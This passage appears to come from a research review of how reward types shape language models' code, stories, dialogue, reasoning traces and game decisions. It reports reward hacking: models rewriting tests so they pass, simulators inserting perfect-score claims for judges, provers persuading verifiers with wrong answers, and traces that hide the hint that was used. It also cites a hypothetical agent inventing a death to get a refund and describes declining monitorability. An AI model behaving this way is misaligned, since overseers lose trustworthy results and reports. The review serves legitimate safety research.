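For the first test, Damani and colleagues used 22,000 faulty programs from programming competitions, each with a fix written by a person. They told the model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to correct the code and not to rewrite everything from scratch. They then compared the size of the model's edits with that of the human ones, counting the tokens that each fix inserted or deleted.

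With the outcome reward alone, the model learned to rewrite programs from scratch. More of its programs passed the tests, but its edits were far larger than people's. The combined reward raised accuracy by about as much, from 50% to 65%, and its edits closely matched human fixes in size. Imitation training and the discriminator alone kept edits small but barely improved accuracy.

One program in the appendix used the wrong symbol for powers and tried to sort a list in a way that left it with no list. The model trained by imitation corrected only the first mistake. The model trained on outcomes replaced the program with a new one, which was also wrong. The model trained on the combined reward corrected both mistakes and changed little else.

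This is fairly direct evidence that an outcome reward can move code away from what people write, even when the tests are sound, but it concerns only one feature of the code. The discriminator never received the model's reasoning trace, so nothing in the reward favoured human-like reasoning, and a model could arrive at a small, ordinary-looking patch through reasoning that no programmer would use.

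### Stories

The second test used 25,000 highly rated stories that people posted on Reddit in response to writing prompts. A story has no correct answer, so Damani and colleagues counted the model's story as a success if an LLM judge preferred it to a human story for the same prompt. They call this a verifiable reward, but it is closer to a preference reward with a language model in place of the human rater.

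GPT-5.5, a different and stronger judge than the one used in training, did the final evaluation. Training on the training judge's preference alone gave the highest win rate against human stories, and the combined reward came close, raising the rate from 2% to 22%. GPT-5.5 also labelled 200 stories from each model on 15 features, such as genre, pacing and tone. After training on the judge's preference alone, more than half the stories were ominous, compared with 10% of human ones. About 30% were overwritten, compared with almost none of the stories by people and the other models.

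The training judge's instructions may explain part of this. Its criteria included imagery and tension, and an ominous, heavily descriptive story has plenty of both. A few such stories might have deserved to win, but the reward was based on comparing one story with another, so it didn't depend on how many similar stories the model had already written.

Plain imitation training on the human examples left the model's stories further from human stories on the labelled features than before. The stories resembled the examples on the surface but lost coherence and got stuck in loops. Small errors can build up when a model continues from its own text, and imitation training gives it no practice at recovering from them.

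### Rigged tests

The third test was Countdown-Code, an arithmetic game with a deliberate loophole. The model receives three or four numbers and has to combine them to reach a target. It returns two files, its solution and the test that checks the solution. It is supposed to leave the test unchanged, but the reward comes from running the returned test, so a model can get full reward by rigging the test.

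The model trained on the outcome reward learned to change the test. In one problem, it had to make 56 from the numbers 2, 29 and 54, and it gave up on the arithmetic and changed the test. The model trained on the combined reward tried eleven wrong combinations in its reasoning trace before it found that 54 / 2 + 29 = 56. Across all problems, the combined reward raised the share solved honestly from 20% to 60%, close to what the model achieved when Damani and colleagues rewarded it with the original test.

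Hacking (rigging the test without solving the problem) briefly became more common around step 30 of this training and then fell to almost nothing. The discriminator could explain the fall, because it would have given hacks lower scores as they became more common. About 10% of the demonstrations contained hacks, so if hacks had reached 90% of the model's passing outputs, an ideal discriminator would have given each hack a score of 0.1 and each honest solution 0.9.

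The demonstrations came from OpenAI's model o4-mini, though, not from people. The experiment therefore shows that resemblance to mostly honest examples can discourage cheating, but not that resemblance to people does. An ideal discriminator would stop penalizing hacks once they were as common as in the demonstrations, where the rate was 10%. The trained model's rate was only 1%, so exact matching can't be the whole explanation. If most of the demonstrations had contained hacks, the discriminator would probably have encouraged cheating.

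### Why the KL penalty did so little

Damani and colleagues also tried the standard method of training the model to imitate the demonstrations, then training it on outcomes with a KL penalty for departing from the imitation-trained model. On Countdown-Code, the hacking rate stayed above 96% with no penalty and with penalty weights of $\beta = 0.001$ and $\beta = 0.01$. On stories, a larger penalty preserved some resemblance to human writing but kept the win rate lower. Even the largest penalty left the stories further from human ones than the combined reward did.

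They explain that the penalty measures changes token by token, while cheating is a property of the whole output. A rigged test can reuse most of the original file, so its text stays fairly close to what the imitation-trained model would write. A discriminator that reads the complete file can easily detect the difference.

These penalties were also very weak. With $\beta = 0.01$, the reweighting formula for a KL penalty multiplies the odds of a passing output over a failing one by $e^{100}$. A much stronger penalty would probably have reduced hacking, but it would also have held back honest solutions, since hacks and honest solutions earn the same reward.

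But the formula doesn't explain all of the hacking. Ideal training with a pass/fail reward never makes a correct answer less likely, so if the model began by solving about 20% of the problems honestly, it should have hacked at most 80% of the time after training. Instead it hacked more than 96% of the time, which leaves under 4% for honest solutions, so real training made the model worse at the task. This fits the analysis by Moya and colleagues, in which hacks that start out common can make correct answers rarer while the reward keeps rising.

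A KL penalty probably worked so well in Diplomacy partly because it applied to a player's orders for a whole turn, which are much closer to a plan than a token is. Another likely reason is that the penalty was strong relative to the reward. A single turn usually changes a player's expected score only slightly, so even a modest penalty can outweigh the gain from an unusual move. In Countdown-Code, by contrast, one rigged test raises the reward from 0 to 1.

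### Repetitive chords

In *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) found a similar weakness in the KL penalty. They trained a model to play chords under a melody without knowing which notes would come next. The reward came mainly from networks that had learned to recognise which chords belong with which melody, so it was neither a human rating nor an exact check.

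The model learned to repeat a few chords that go with almost anything, despite a KL penalty and another penalty for playing the same chord more than four times in a row. Adding a discriminator's score to the reward restored much of the variety, and the chords still fitted the melody.

Twelve experienced musicians then played with three versions of the system. They rated the one with the discriminator significantly higher than an earlier system without it for how fast it adapted and how much control they felt they had. One complained that the earlier system "just keeps giving me the same two chords". The earlier system had also trained on less data and lacked a separate term for variety, so the discriminator may not fully explain the higher ratings. Simulations in which the researchers removed only the discriminator are better evidence of its effect, and variety fell in those too.

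### A judge's score or the words people said

Researchers can reward resemblance even more directly in conversation, because they can look up what the person said next. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) compared two rewards for training a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, to predict the next reply in everyday conversations.

The first reward was a score from an LLM judge, which compared the model's reply with the real one and rated how similar its meaning was and how much of the real reply's information it included. The second reward used no judge and was the probability that the model gave to the real reply. When the model reasoned first, this reward reinforced the thoughts that made the person's actual words more likely.

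Two people then compared each model's replies with the real ones, without knowing which was which, and chose the more natural and appropriate reply. A win rate of 50% would mean they liked the model's replies as much as the real ones. In the table, a log-probability closer to zero is better, and a drop of 1 means the probability is about 2.7 times lower.

| Training | Average log-probability of the real reply | Win rate against the real reply |
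|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Imitation of real replies | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Judge's score, without reasoning | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge's score, with reasoning | −10.2 | 0% |
| Probability of the real reply, with reasoning | −1.24 | 49.75% |

The judge's scores rose throughout training while the replies became less human. The model wrote long, overly accommodating speeches, repeated details from the conversation and sometimes put several alternative replies in brackets. When the researchers added a reward based on length, the model found other ways to raise its score. Reasoning made the problem worse when the reward was the judge's score, but helped when the reward was the probability of the real reply.

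The figure of −10.2 probably exaggerates how strange the replies were. A model that has settled on a reply in its reasoning will give a low probability to any other reply, even an ordinary one. The win rates don't have this problem, though they come from only two people and 100 conversations per model. The judge was also a small model, and Gandhi and colleagues report that these tricks worked less well on the much stronger Claude Opus 4.5.

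Even so, this is the most informative result about preference rewards, because the judge was shown the human reply and was meant to measure similarity to it. Training a model on a reward for resembling humans can still make it less human-like if a judge has to assess the resemblance.

The direction of the change depends on how the judge scores. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ODYSSIM*, trained models to simulate people in a wide range of situations. In two sets of tasks the judge subtracted points for mistakes, and in one of these the model learned to give replies like "I'm fine", which contain little that could be wrong. Zhou and colleagues responded by changing the scoring and adding rewards for matching the length and wording of real replies. In a third set, where a judge rated social interactions, the model inserted statements into the dialogue claiming that the relationship deserved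 a perfect score. Adding a detector and a penalty for such statements reduced them from 20–25% of cases to nearly none.

Resemblance to people has to be measured over many outputs, which a judge scoring one reply at a time can't do. "I'm fine" is a very human reply and would pass any test of resemblance on its own, but it stops being human-like when the model gives it to everyone.

### What the results imply for the two rewards

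In these experiments, reward from tests and reward from LLM judges both moved models away from human behaviour. Tests led to wholesale rewrites and rigged files, and judges led to ominous stories and long-winded replies. Models stayed much closer to human behaviour when the reward included a direct comparison with what people had done. Including that comparison seems to matter more for keeping outputs human-like than whether the rest of the reward comes from a test or a judge.

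The evidence against human raters is weaker than the evidence against LLM judges, because none of the language experiments used people's ratings as a reward. The two people in the dialogue study never preferred the judge-trained model's replies, so ratings from them would presumably have discouraged its worst tendencies. But a rater who sees one story at a time can't know that half of the model's other stories are ominous too, so better judgment of individual outputs wouldn't correct the repetition.

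In bug fixing and stories, models trained with the combined reward did about as well as those trained on success alone, and in Diplomacy the pull towards human behaviour improved results against people. This suggests that much of the unhuman behaviour wasn't necessary for success, and that models learned it because it was easier to learn or because the reward didn't discourage it.

### The costs of rewarding resemblance

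Training against a discriminator is unstable because the reward keeps changing. If the discriminator becomes too good, it rejects every output, and the reward no longer shows which changes would help. Damani and colleagues trained the discriminator for 20 steps before they started training the model, then updated it only when its accuracy fell below 80%. They also mixed old outputs into its training so that it could still detect earlier tricks. These measures reduced the instability but didn't eliminate it. Wu and colleagues similarly froze their discriminator whenever the music model fell too far behind.

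Damani and colleagues also tried adding the discriminator's score to the outcome reward instead of multiplying the two. With addition, a hack still received at least 1 for passing, more than an honest failure could receive. Adding them made little difference in bug fixing but weakened the protection against hacking on Countdown-Code.

Developers also have to choose which features to compare. When the story discriminator received the full text, it relied heavily on length, and the length of the model's stories rose and fell during training. Damani and colleagues got better results by giving it short summaries of plot, style and tone written by another language model. Stories that resemble human ones in those features may still differ in others. A developer who wanted human-like plans would need features that describe plans, such as which steps a person takes and in what order, but these experiments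 mostly compared finished work.

The discriminator is a learned model and can make mistakes. Rewarding an AI for fooling it could teach the AI to look human in the chosen features without actually behaving like a human, which is similar to the worry about raters. Retraining the discriminator makes this harder, but only for differences that show in the features.

Finally, the method needs demonstrations. Damani and colleagues used 15,000 to 25,000 training examples per task and leave settings with few demonstrations to future work. Bug fixes and short stories are easy to collect in such numbers, but records of how people run a company or manage a research project are much scarcer. If nobody has solved a problem, there are no human solutions to compare with, and a developer would have to rely on examples from easier problems.

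## Whether people can still follow the plan: studies of solutions and reasoning traces

Readability, meaning whether people can follow a model's work, is easier to study than typicality because researchers don't need to know how people would have done the work themselves. They can show someone a solution, set a time limit and see whether the person can tell if it is right.

A readable plan may still be one that no person would make, like the week of seven unfamiliar dinners. A readable account of what the model did may also be false. For example, the agent that invented a death in the family to get an airline refund might write that it quoted the refund policy. That account would be easy to follow and would describe what many people would do, but it would be untrue.

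### Solutions rewarded only for the right answer

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured how an outcome reward affects readability. Working at OpenAI, they used models from the GPT-4 family and school mathematics word problems. Their starting model had been trained on mathematical text that included human-written derivations. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, using a small KL penalty and a program that checked only the final answer.

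The model became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer because it began to solve each question in several ways. Late in training, they became largely unintelligible even when the answer was right. Kirchner and colleagues describe them as very different from human-written solutions, so the outcome reward made them both less readable and less typical of human writing. Something similar may have happened to the tangled programs that Wen and colleagues' models wrote to pass two simple tests.

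To measure the loss, Kirchner and colleagues showed solutions to 75 contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge each one. The contractors saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from each stage of training, so guessing would have been right half the time. They had to judge the whole solution, not just the final number. The study collected about 16,000 judgments.

OpenAI's summary of the study, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that contractors made nearly twice as many errors when checking solutions from a highly trained model as they did with a less trained one. They also took longer to reach a correct verdict. The effect was largest on questions that the model couldn't reliably solve, where a person most needs to catch its mistakes.

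Forty-five seconds is little time to check a solution that works through the problem three times, so some of the extra errors may come from length alone. Kirchner and colleagues also note that they could have stopped training earlier and kept a less accurate but more readable model, but they knew of no principled way to decide when to stop.

### Rewarding solutions that a weaker model can check

Kirchner and colleagues then tried to keep the solutions readable without asking people to rate them. They trained a much smaller model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct. Its pretraining used about a thousandth of the large model's computing power.

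The large model had to write correct solutions that the verifier found convincing in its helpful role, and convincing wrong ones in its sneaky role. After each round, the researchers retrained a verifier on a mixture that included the latest sneaky solutions, then trained the large model against it. Ideally, the verifier would end up accepting every correct solution from the helpful role and rejecting every wrong solution that a model of the same kind could write.

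The reward depended on both correctness and the verifier's score, which the researchers shifted so that the average over a batch of attempts at the same problem was zero. In the helpful role it worked like this:

| Solution | Score above average | Score below average |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | the score | −1 |
| Wrong | minus the score | −1 |

In the sneaky role, the two entries in the middle column swap. A correct solution that the verifier rates as unconvincing therefore earns −1, no better than an unconvincing wrong one. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, but training went worse. They suspect that the two roles developed different styles, so the verifier could learn to tell the styles apart without learning to find mistakes.

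Over successive rounds, contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions, which ended up about as easy to check as the starting model's solutions. With this training, the model gained about half as much accuracy as it would have from training on correctness alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, give the final accuracies as 60% with this training and 80% with training on correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call the difference a "legibility tax".

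Not every change made the solutions more typical. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The starting model answered in two lines. After five rounds of training, the model restated each fact from the question before using it. The longer solution is easier to check line by line, but few people would write that much to calculate 3 × 3 and 5 × 9.

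The method also needed a verifier of the right size. With one only a tenth as large, the model's solution to the same problem repeatedly said it would define some useful concepts and concluded that someone had paid 385 dollars. With a verifier as large as the model, accuracy was high but the solutions were hard to read.

One version of these experiments rewarded the verifier's score and ignored correctness, which made it the closest to a preference reward. In early rounds, the model learned to persuade the verifier with wrong solutions, and its accuracy fell below 20%. Ten contractors in a pilot study got no better at judging its solutions from round to round. But they saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the result. No version used human ratings as a reward, so the study can't show whether such a reward would have kept the solutions readable.

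### Separating the solving from the explaining

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that the tax might shrink if one model solved the problem and another explained the solution. Kim and Lee built such a system from Llama-2-7B, a small open model. They trained a solver for correctness only, froze it, and then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions for a verifier. The translator earned a positive reward only if it kept the solver's answer, that answer was correct, and the verifier found the rewrite more convincing than average.

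| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained to solve and explain | 22.3% |

The tax nearly disappears, but this is almost guaranteed, because a translator that keeps the solver's answers also keeps its accuracy. The single model's result is also much worse than in the original experiment, which makes the improvement look larger. Kim and Lee didn't test whether people can check the translations, which matters more. They report that the rewritten solutions generally became shorter and better organised, and that a translator trying to fool the verifier took longer to succeed in the second round than in the first.

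Kim and Lee call their translator "faithful", meaning only that its final answer matches the solver's, which it did 99.8% of the time. If the solver got 45 by a lucky guess and the translator supplied a sound derivation, the translator would still count as faithful. In mathematics this does little harm, because a valid derivation proves the answer however the solver found it. In the refund case it would be a serious failure, because the customer would read an account that correctly reported the refund but left out the invented funeral.

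### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and its mixed languages

DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained from a base model with an outcome reward. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025). But its reasoning traces were often hard to read. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* quotes DeepSeek's own complaints about poor readability and mixed languages within a response.

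Bilingual people also switch languages mid-thought, so the mixing isn't strong evidence that the model's plans were strange. But it does make the reasoning harder to follow for a reader who knows only one of the languages.

DeepSeek began training its next model, R1, by having it imitate long reasoning traces. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) explains that these included some of R1-Zero's own traces, which DeepSeek had filtered and human annotators had corrected. DeepSeek then repeated the outcome training with an extra reward for keeping to one language.

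DeepSeek tested the effects of this extra reward by training a smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, with and without it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's report, shows that the reward kept the model's language consistent, whereas without it the model mixed languages more and more as training continued. Mathematics scores were about the same either way, and coding scores were slightly lower with the language reward. DeepSeek accepted the lower coding scores because the reward matched human preferences and made the output more readable.

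That loss is small, but writing in one language is a low standard, since a trace can be in perfect English and still make no sense to a reader. The full R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, above R1-Zero, so a model with more readable traces can also be more accurate. But R1 went through additional stages of training, so the comparison doesn't show how readability itself affected accuracy.

*Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) followed models through outcome training in several languages and found that their reasoning reverted to the language that dominated their pretraining. Performance fell badly in languages with little training text. This fits the mathematics of outcome training, which tends to make common habits more common when there is no strong penalty. Someone who asked a question in another language might then be unable to follow the reasoning, even if an English speaker could read it easily.

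*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* asks whether a model could think in any language it likes and translate the result for the user. Kim and Lee's system makes much the same split, and both carry the risk that a clear translation may not describe the reasoning that produced the answer.

### Thinking trained with a preference reward

Bhaskar and colleagues trained models that also write out their thinking but get their reward from human preferences, which makes them a natural comparison. To see how the plans in the traces changed, they compared traces from their best model, built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, before and after reinforcement learning. GPT-4.1-mini, a language model, picked out the traits that differed, and the researchers then compared how strongly each version showed them on 1,024 user requests.

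Before reinforcement learning, the model usually planned from the top down, laying out sections and subsections and then working through a checklist. After reinforcement learning, it started with the constraints in the request and the relevant subtopics, grouped its ideas into themes, and then settled the details. It also revised earlier parts of the plan. When a user wanted a thread of tweets, for example, the model listed the requirements, planned the order of the tweets, and noted what to fix before writing them.

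Bhaskar and colleagues think these are often the habits of good writers. If they are right, the preference reward moved the model's plans towards those of a skilled person. Theirs is one of the few experiments that examined plans directly, but they didn't compare the traces with any person's plans. The model had learned its earlier style from thinking traces that Gemini 2.5 Flash made up for the training examples, because Gemini's real traces weren't available. So the preference reward replaced one artificial style of planning with another that sounds more like a good writer's.

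The study also provides little evidence that preference reward keeps traces readable. The reward model never scored the traces, and the researchers didn't measure how well people could follow them. Training lasted only about 120 steps, whereas Kirchner and colleagues' solutions kept getting worse between 3,000 and 7,000 steps.

Planning first helped the models exploit the reward. In one test, Bhaskar and colleagues added a large bonus for any response that contained the word "absolutely". After 70 steps, the word appeared in 96% of responses from the model that planned first, compared with 19% from a matched model that answered straight away. By step 100, both were at about 95%. In ordinary training without the bonus, the planning model learned to use fewer bullet points than the other model, but its share of responses with self-praise rose by 22 percentage points, compared with 11 for the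 other model. A plan can therefore read more like a writer's and still lead to responses that exploit the reward model.

### Clear traces that leave out the real reason

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought (CoT), can read well without showing what produced the answer. *TRACE* (2026), a proposal for making AI agents' decisions easier to audit, cites several findings of this kind. Models can reach the same answer even after researchers cut short or corrupt their written reasoning, which suggests that they often don't depend on it. When reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning use a hint to get the answer, they mention it in the trace only a minority of the time.

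If a model takes the answer from a hint and then writes out a textbook derivation, a person can follow every line, and might well have written the same ones, but the trace misrepresents where the answer came from. A trace from R1-Zero that switches between Chinese and English could instead record the model's reasoning accurately but be readable to few people. Rewarding a trace for how it reads can also make it less informative, which is one of the concerns in Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*.

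### Reasoning traces in 2026

Outside researchers have trouble measuring the traces of the leading proprietary models, because the companies often release only summaries. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) therefore studied 84,396 traces from 12 open models, using problems from mathematics competitions, graduate-level science and the American law school admission test.

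Small language models took the place of human readers. A small model received the opening of a trace, then progressively longer portions, and tried to finish the problem each time. A trace scored well if the small model's average accuracy across these lengths was high. A trace that skips steps or puts everything useful at the end scores badly.

Models that solved more problems tended to write less useful traces, with a correlation of −0.39, but the pattern is uneven. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 models and ranked 11th for usefulness, while Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 tied for third on accuracy and ranked first and third for usefulness. The two rankings correlate at only about −0.17.

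A trace that helps a small model may be hard for a person to follow. DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2-Thinking wrote thousands of tokens per problem, with a lot of repetition and many changes of direction. Gemma-3-12B averaged 686 tokens with little of either, but ranked only seventh. The 12 models also differ in size, data and training recipe, so the rankings can't isolate the effect of any particular reward.

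Reports on the most advanced models suggest that their reasoning is becoming harder to follow. Anthropic, for example, describes Mythos 5's traces as denser and fuller of jargon. OpenAI's September 2026 safety evaluation found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *Lo más inquietante de GPT-6 Astra y Claude Fable 5.1*, an article on the Spanish technology site Xataka. OpenAI did not conclude that Astra systematically hides its reasoning. Monitoring depends on traces being both readable and faithful, so a decline in either could make a model harder to monitor.

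OpenAI also compared its models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra and found, according to the Russian business outlet Инк, that newer models can increasingly solve hard problems without writing out the intermediate steps. It attributes the loss of transparency to greater ability, changes in architecture, training methods and efforts to save computing power. The architectural change may be substantial, since Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a report that Astra uses a technique called "recurrent depth", which lets it reason outside the usual sequence of steps.

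It is therefore hard to tell how much of the recent decline comes from outcome training. The controlled experiments show that such training can make reasoning less readable, since the reasoning of both Kirchner and colleagues' model and DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model became harder to read as the same training continued. But a model that does more of its reasoning internally would write less of it down under any reward. If outcome training is the main cause, the decline would weaken Byrnes's inference from readable traces that imitation dominates. Outcome training can also help monitoring. A study described in The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* found that it made models far less able to alter their traces on request, although Xataka reports that Astra has gained some of that control.

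The trend extends to the text users read. Thomas Hikaru Clark, Matias Martin and Kyle Mahowald found that AI prose has become denser and relies more than human prose on grammatical constructions known to slow readers down (reported in Physics arXiv Blog, 2026, *AI writing has become harder to read. This is why*). They think this is because companies now train models more for correctness and efficiency than for being understood. That is plausible, but companies also train final responses on preference rewards, which evidently haven't been enough to prevent the change.

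Cost may push companies toward models that are harder to monitor. Инк describes earlier work by OpenAI in which a fairly small model with a long reasoning trace sometimes matched a more powerful model with a short one. The small model was easier to monitor, but its long trace took more computing power, which a company answering millions of requests would have to pay for on each one.

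## How well trained models match recorded human decisions

To judge whether a model's choices are typical of people, researchers need a record of what people chose in the same situation. Behavioural economists have many such records from experiments in which volunteers bargain, gamble or share money. These decisions are much simpler than a plan for getting a refund, but a volunteer who plays many rounds with the same partner is at least following a course of action.

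### Predicting people's moves

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 open base models with "aligned" versions from the same developers. The aligned versions had usually gone through instruction tuning and then either RLHF or direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model.

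The models had to predict 10,050 decisions that people made in four families of games:

- **Bargaining** (1,788 decisions). Two players take turns proposing how to split a sum of money that loses value with each round.
- **Persuasion** (3,180). Over 20 rounds, a seller who profits from every sale describes products of varying quality, and the buyer decides whether to buy.
- **Negotiation** (1,182). A buyer and a seller exchange price offers, and can walk away to deal with someone else.
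- **Repeated matrix games** (3,900). In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither does. In the Battle of the Sexes, the players want to coordinate but prefer different options.

The opponents were language models. Participants in the matrix games knew that this was possible, and nobody told the others.

For each decision, Shapira and colleagues gave the model the rules, the history of the game and the beginning of an answer. They then read off the probabilities that the model gave to the possible next tokens, without letting it write anything. For a choice between accepting and rejecting, the prediction is

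$$p_{\text{accept}} = \frac{p(\text{"accept"})}{p(\text{"accept"})+p(\text{"reject"})}$$

If a model gives 0.54 to "accept", 0.36 to "reject" and the rest to other tokens, its predicted chance of acceptance is 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.36), or 60%. Shapira and colleagues correlated these predictions with what people did, and the model with the higher correlation won each pairwise comparison. They left out a comparison if either model put less than 80% of its probability on the available choices, or if neither reached a correlation of 0.3.

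| Decisions | Base model wins | Aligned model wins |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot matrix games | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Base models matched human decisions better than aligned models in games with several rounds, winning 213 comparisons to 22. Aligned models did better on 2,416 matrix games that people played only once, by about 4.1 to 1, and on 1,001 choices between two gambles, by 2.2 to 1. Aligned models also matched decisions better in the first round of the longer games, by 61 to 32 in bargaining, 39 to 33 in negotiation and 30 to 23 in persuasion. From the second round on, base models did better in bargaining, by 82 to 4.

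The result for longer games is robust. Without the exclusions, base models still won by 380 to 100. Their advantage was about 5 to 1 when both models received the same plain text, and slightly larger when both received the chat format designed for the aligned model. Telling the models to predict what a participant decided, or to act selfishly or emotionally, made little difference. The gap was wider among larger models.

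A base model could beat its aligned version and still predict people poorly. No model reached a correlation of 0.5 in bargaining, persuasion or negotiation, so even the best left most of the variation in people's choices unexplained. Some aligned models did worse than guessing. For Llama 3.1 70B, the correlation in bargaining was 0.39 before post-training and −0.27 after, so the aligned version tended to expect acceptance where people refused.

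### Behaviour that people endorse

Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training makes a model better at predicting behaviour that people endorse but worse at predicting what they actually do. Raters like answers that are cooperative, fair and socially appropriate, but a player who has received three insulting offers may reject a fourth out of spite, even if it is worth taking. In the first round, players have nothing to avenge, so they behave more as they think they should. The aligned versions did not predict worse everywhere, as they would have if post-training had simply damaged the models' knowledge of people.

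This explanation works only if "should" covers two different standards, what a rater would approve of and what game theory recommends. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, game theory recommends betrayal, which a rater who values cooperation would presumably mark down. Aligned models won on that type of game too, by 57 to 14.

Across the one-shot games, the aligned models' predictions were closer to the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own. People's choices also follow the equilibrium fairly well in these games, with a correlation of 0.62. So the aligned models may have predicted those choices better because they had learned more textbook game theory, which could have come from worked examples in instruction tuning as easily as from ratings. Shapira and colleagues suggest that the abundance of such games in training text contributes to the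 result.

The case for an effect of preference training is stronger in the longer games, where the aligned models missed the retaliation and distrust that build up between players. But most of these models had both instruction tuning and preference training, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

### Questions that divide people

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, tested predictions about groups. They combined 20 datasets, ranging from attitude surveys to moral dilemmas and risky choices, and had 45 models predict what share of a group would pick each answer. Their score compares the model's shares, $Q$, with people's shares, $P$, and with an even split, $U$:

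$$S = 100\left(1-\frac{\mathrm{TVD}(P,Q)}{\mathrm{TVD}(P,U)}\right)$$

Total variation distance (TVD) is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares. Suppose 80% of people would divert a runaway train and 20% would do nothing. An even split has a TVD of 0.3. A model that predicts 65% and 35% has a TVD of 0.15 and scores 50. In practice, the denominator is an average over each dataset. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8.

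In 13 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, tuning raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where nearly everyone gave the same answer. The gain shrank steadily as people's answers became more varied, and tuning lowered the score above a normalised entropy of about 0.8, on a scale where 0 means everyone agrees and 1 means an even split. With two options, 0.8 is a split of about 76% to 24%.

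Hu and colleagues estimate that tuning adds 6.5 points to SimBench scores by making models better at following instructions and taking on the role of a group, and subtracts 1.7 points by narrowing their answers. This loss fits the mathematics of preference reward, which concentrates probability on the top-rated output. The net gain is also consistent with the results of Shapira and colleagues, because SimBench consists of single questions with no history between players.

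However, the two studies obtained their predictions differently. Hu and colleagues used token probabilities for base models but asked tuned models to state percentages, such as 30% for one option and 70% for the other. When they tried token probabilities on tuned models, every model tested scored much lower, often far below zero. Shapira and colleagues used token probabilities for all models, so they may have underestimated how well the aligned models can predict human decisions.

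Overconfidence probably doesn't account for the whole result. It lowers a correlation less than it lowers SimBench's score, since a model that assigns 99% when it should assign 70% can still rank the decisions correctly. Overconfidence alone also can't make a correlation negative, and the aligned models scored higher on one-shot games by the same method.

Tuned models did especially badly on questions about Machiavellian attitudes, conspiracy beliefs and what people find funny, where even the best models' predictions were often worse than dividing the answers evenly among the options. Hu and colleagues suspect that training for acceptable behaviour makes it harder for a model to represent people who hold unacceptable views. Models also predicted stated opinions better than choices between gambles or in moral dilemmas, and those choices are closer to plans.

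More reasoning did not consistently raise scores. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 27.8 with low reasoning effort and 29.0 with high effort, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 40.8 to 39.5 when it had 4,000 tokens to think. Asking GPT-4.1 to think step by step lowered its score from 34.6 to 33.1. Hu and colleagues suggest that step-by-step reasoning produces overly rational answers, whereas people often rely on quick rules of thumb.

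The lack of variety persists in much newer models. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on records of economic games and personality surveys. General-purpose models predicted the average response more accurately than models trained on behavioural data, but made people look more alike than they are. The specialised models preserved more variety but were often worse at predicting individuals. Training models on a more diverse collection of behavioural records improved both measures.

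Reinforcement learning can also improve imitation when it rewards a model for simulating people. In Zhou and colleagues' project, it raised the average simulation score of an 8-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model from 48.3 to 66.0, though the evaluation used LLM judges in place of people.

### How reasoning models play

A model that predicts people accurately may still choose differently from them, as the Diplomacy agents did when they anticipated human moves and then made stronger ones. A model could correctly predict that 30% of people would refuse an offer, yet accept the offer every time itself. Experiments in which the model is a player come closer to measuring its own plans than experiments in which it predicts what people will do.

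*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) tested models with and without explicit reasoning in six economic games, 100 times each. Developers commonly train reasoning models with outcome reward, so these models are the nearest available test of its effects. In the public goods game, each of four players either keeps some money or puts it into a common pot, which is doubled and divided equally among them. The group earns the most if everyone contributes, but each player earns more by keeping the money. The table shows how often models cooperated.

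| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% |

In ten rounds of the public goods game, groups of four o1 players averaged 740 points and groups of four GPT-4o players averaged 3,932. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by exploiting its contributions, and GPT-4o cooperated less as the rounds went on.

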